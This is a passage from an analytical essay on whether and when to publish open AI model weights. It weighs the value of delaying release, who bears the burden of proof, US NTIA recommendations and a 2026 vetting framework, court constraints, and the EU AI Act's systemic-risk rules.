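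Delay may have other effects that are as permanent as publication. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. While an AI model is withheld, companies could suffer attacks that they would have prevented with it, or build their products on a rival's model and never switch back. A rival might also publish an equally capable model before the tests finish, in which case waiting would only have delayed the danger.

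The value of waiting can also be small in practice. The OECD describes a Costa Rican study in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly. Similarly, a better estimate of the harm from open weights may change the decision more than a refined theory of waiting would.

### Who has to prove their case

When the estimated risk is between 0.2% and 5.5% and the break-even is 1%, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. The developer publishes the weights if critics must show that the release is too dangerous, but keeps them private if the developer must show that it is safe enough.

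In 2024 the US government put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied the most capable open-weight models and counted only their marginal risk. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence either to restrict weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to set warning signs and thresholds for all risks, including unlikely ones, and to consider acting when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit.

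The word "substantially" raises the threshold above break-even. If it means the expected harm must be twice the benefit, the threshold in the $10 billion example rises from 1% to 2%.

NTIA also argued against restrictions because banning releases would stop people from gathering evidence about open models. This argument is strongest for weaker models, whose release can teach people something at low risk. For the most dangerous capabilities, NTIA recommended studying closed models first, since open ones tend to catch up. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", and noted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model. AISI estimated the lag for hacking skills at four to seven months.

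American policy in late 2026 places even fewer demands on open-weight developers. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The White House showed companies the framework for these reviews in August. It is voluntary and exempts open-weight models, according to unnamed people quoted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covers.

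The value of waiting suggests giving priority to testing open models, not exempting them, because a test before release is most useful when nobody can undo the release. The exemption makes more sense if open models stay well behind closed ones that the government has already tested. But testing a closed model can't prevent harm from an open one unless someone is prepared to act on the result.

The US government would also have to justify any ban in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave it little room to regulate open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. If weights are speech, a ban would be hard to justify, because American courts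 rarely let the government block a publication in advance.

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a harm need not be likely to count. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a developer who disagrees must argue otherwise. Developers of these models must test them and assess and reduce their risks, whether or not the weights are public.

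The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Developers who sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to release only models that meet them. Each developer largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the Code and use very different break-even probabilities.

A burden of proof on developers can become a ban in practice if the standard is too strict. For example, showing by tests alone that attackers succeed less than 1% of the time would take about 300 failed attacks in a row. Supporters of open weights are aware of this risk. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

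The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A developer can do this with a hosted model but not with published weights, so the assessment before release matters far more for open-weight models.
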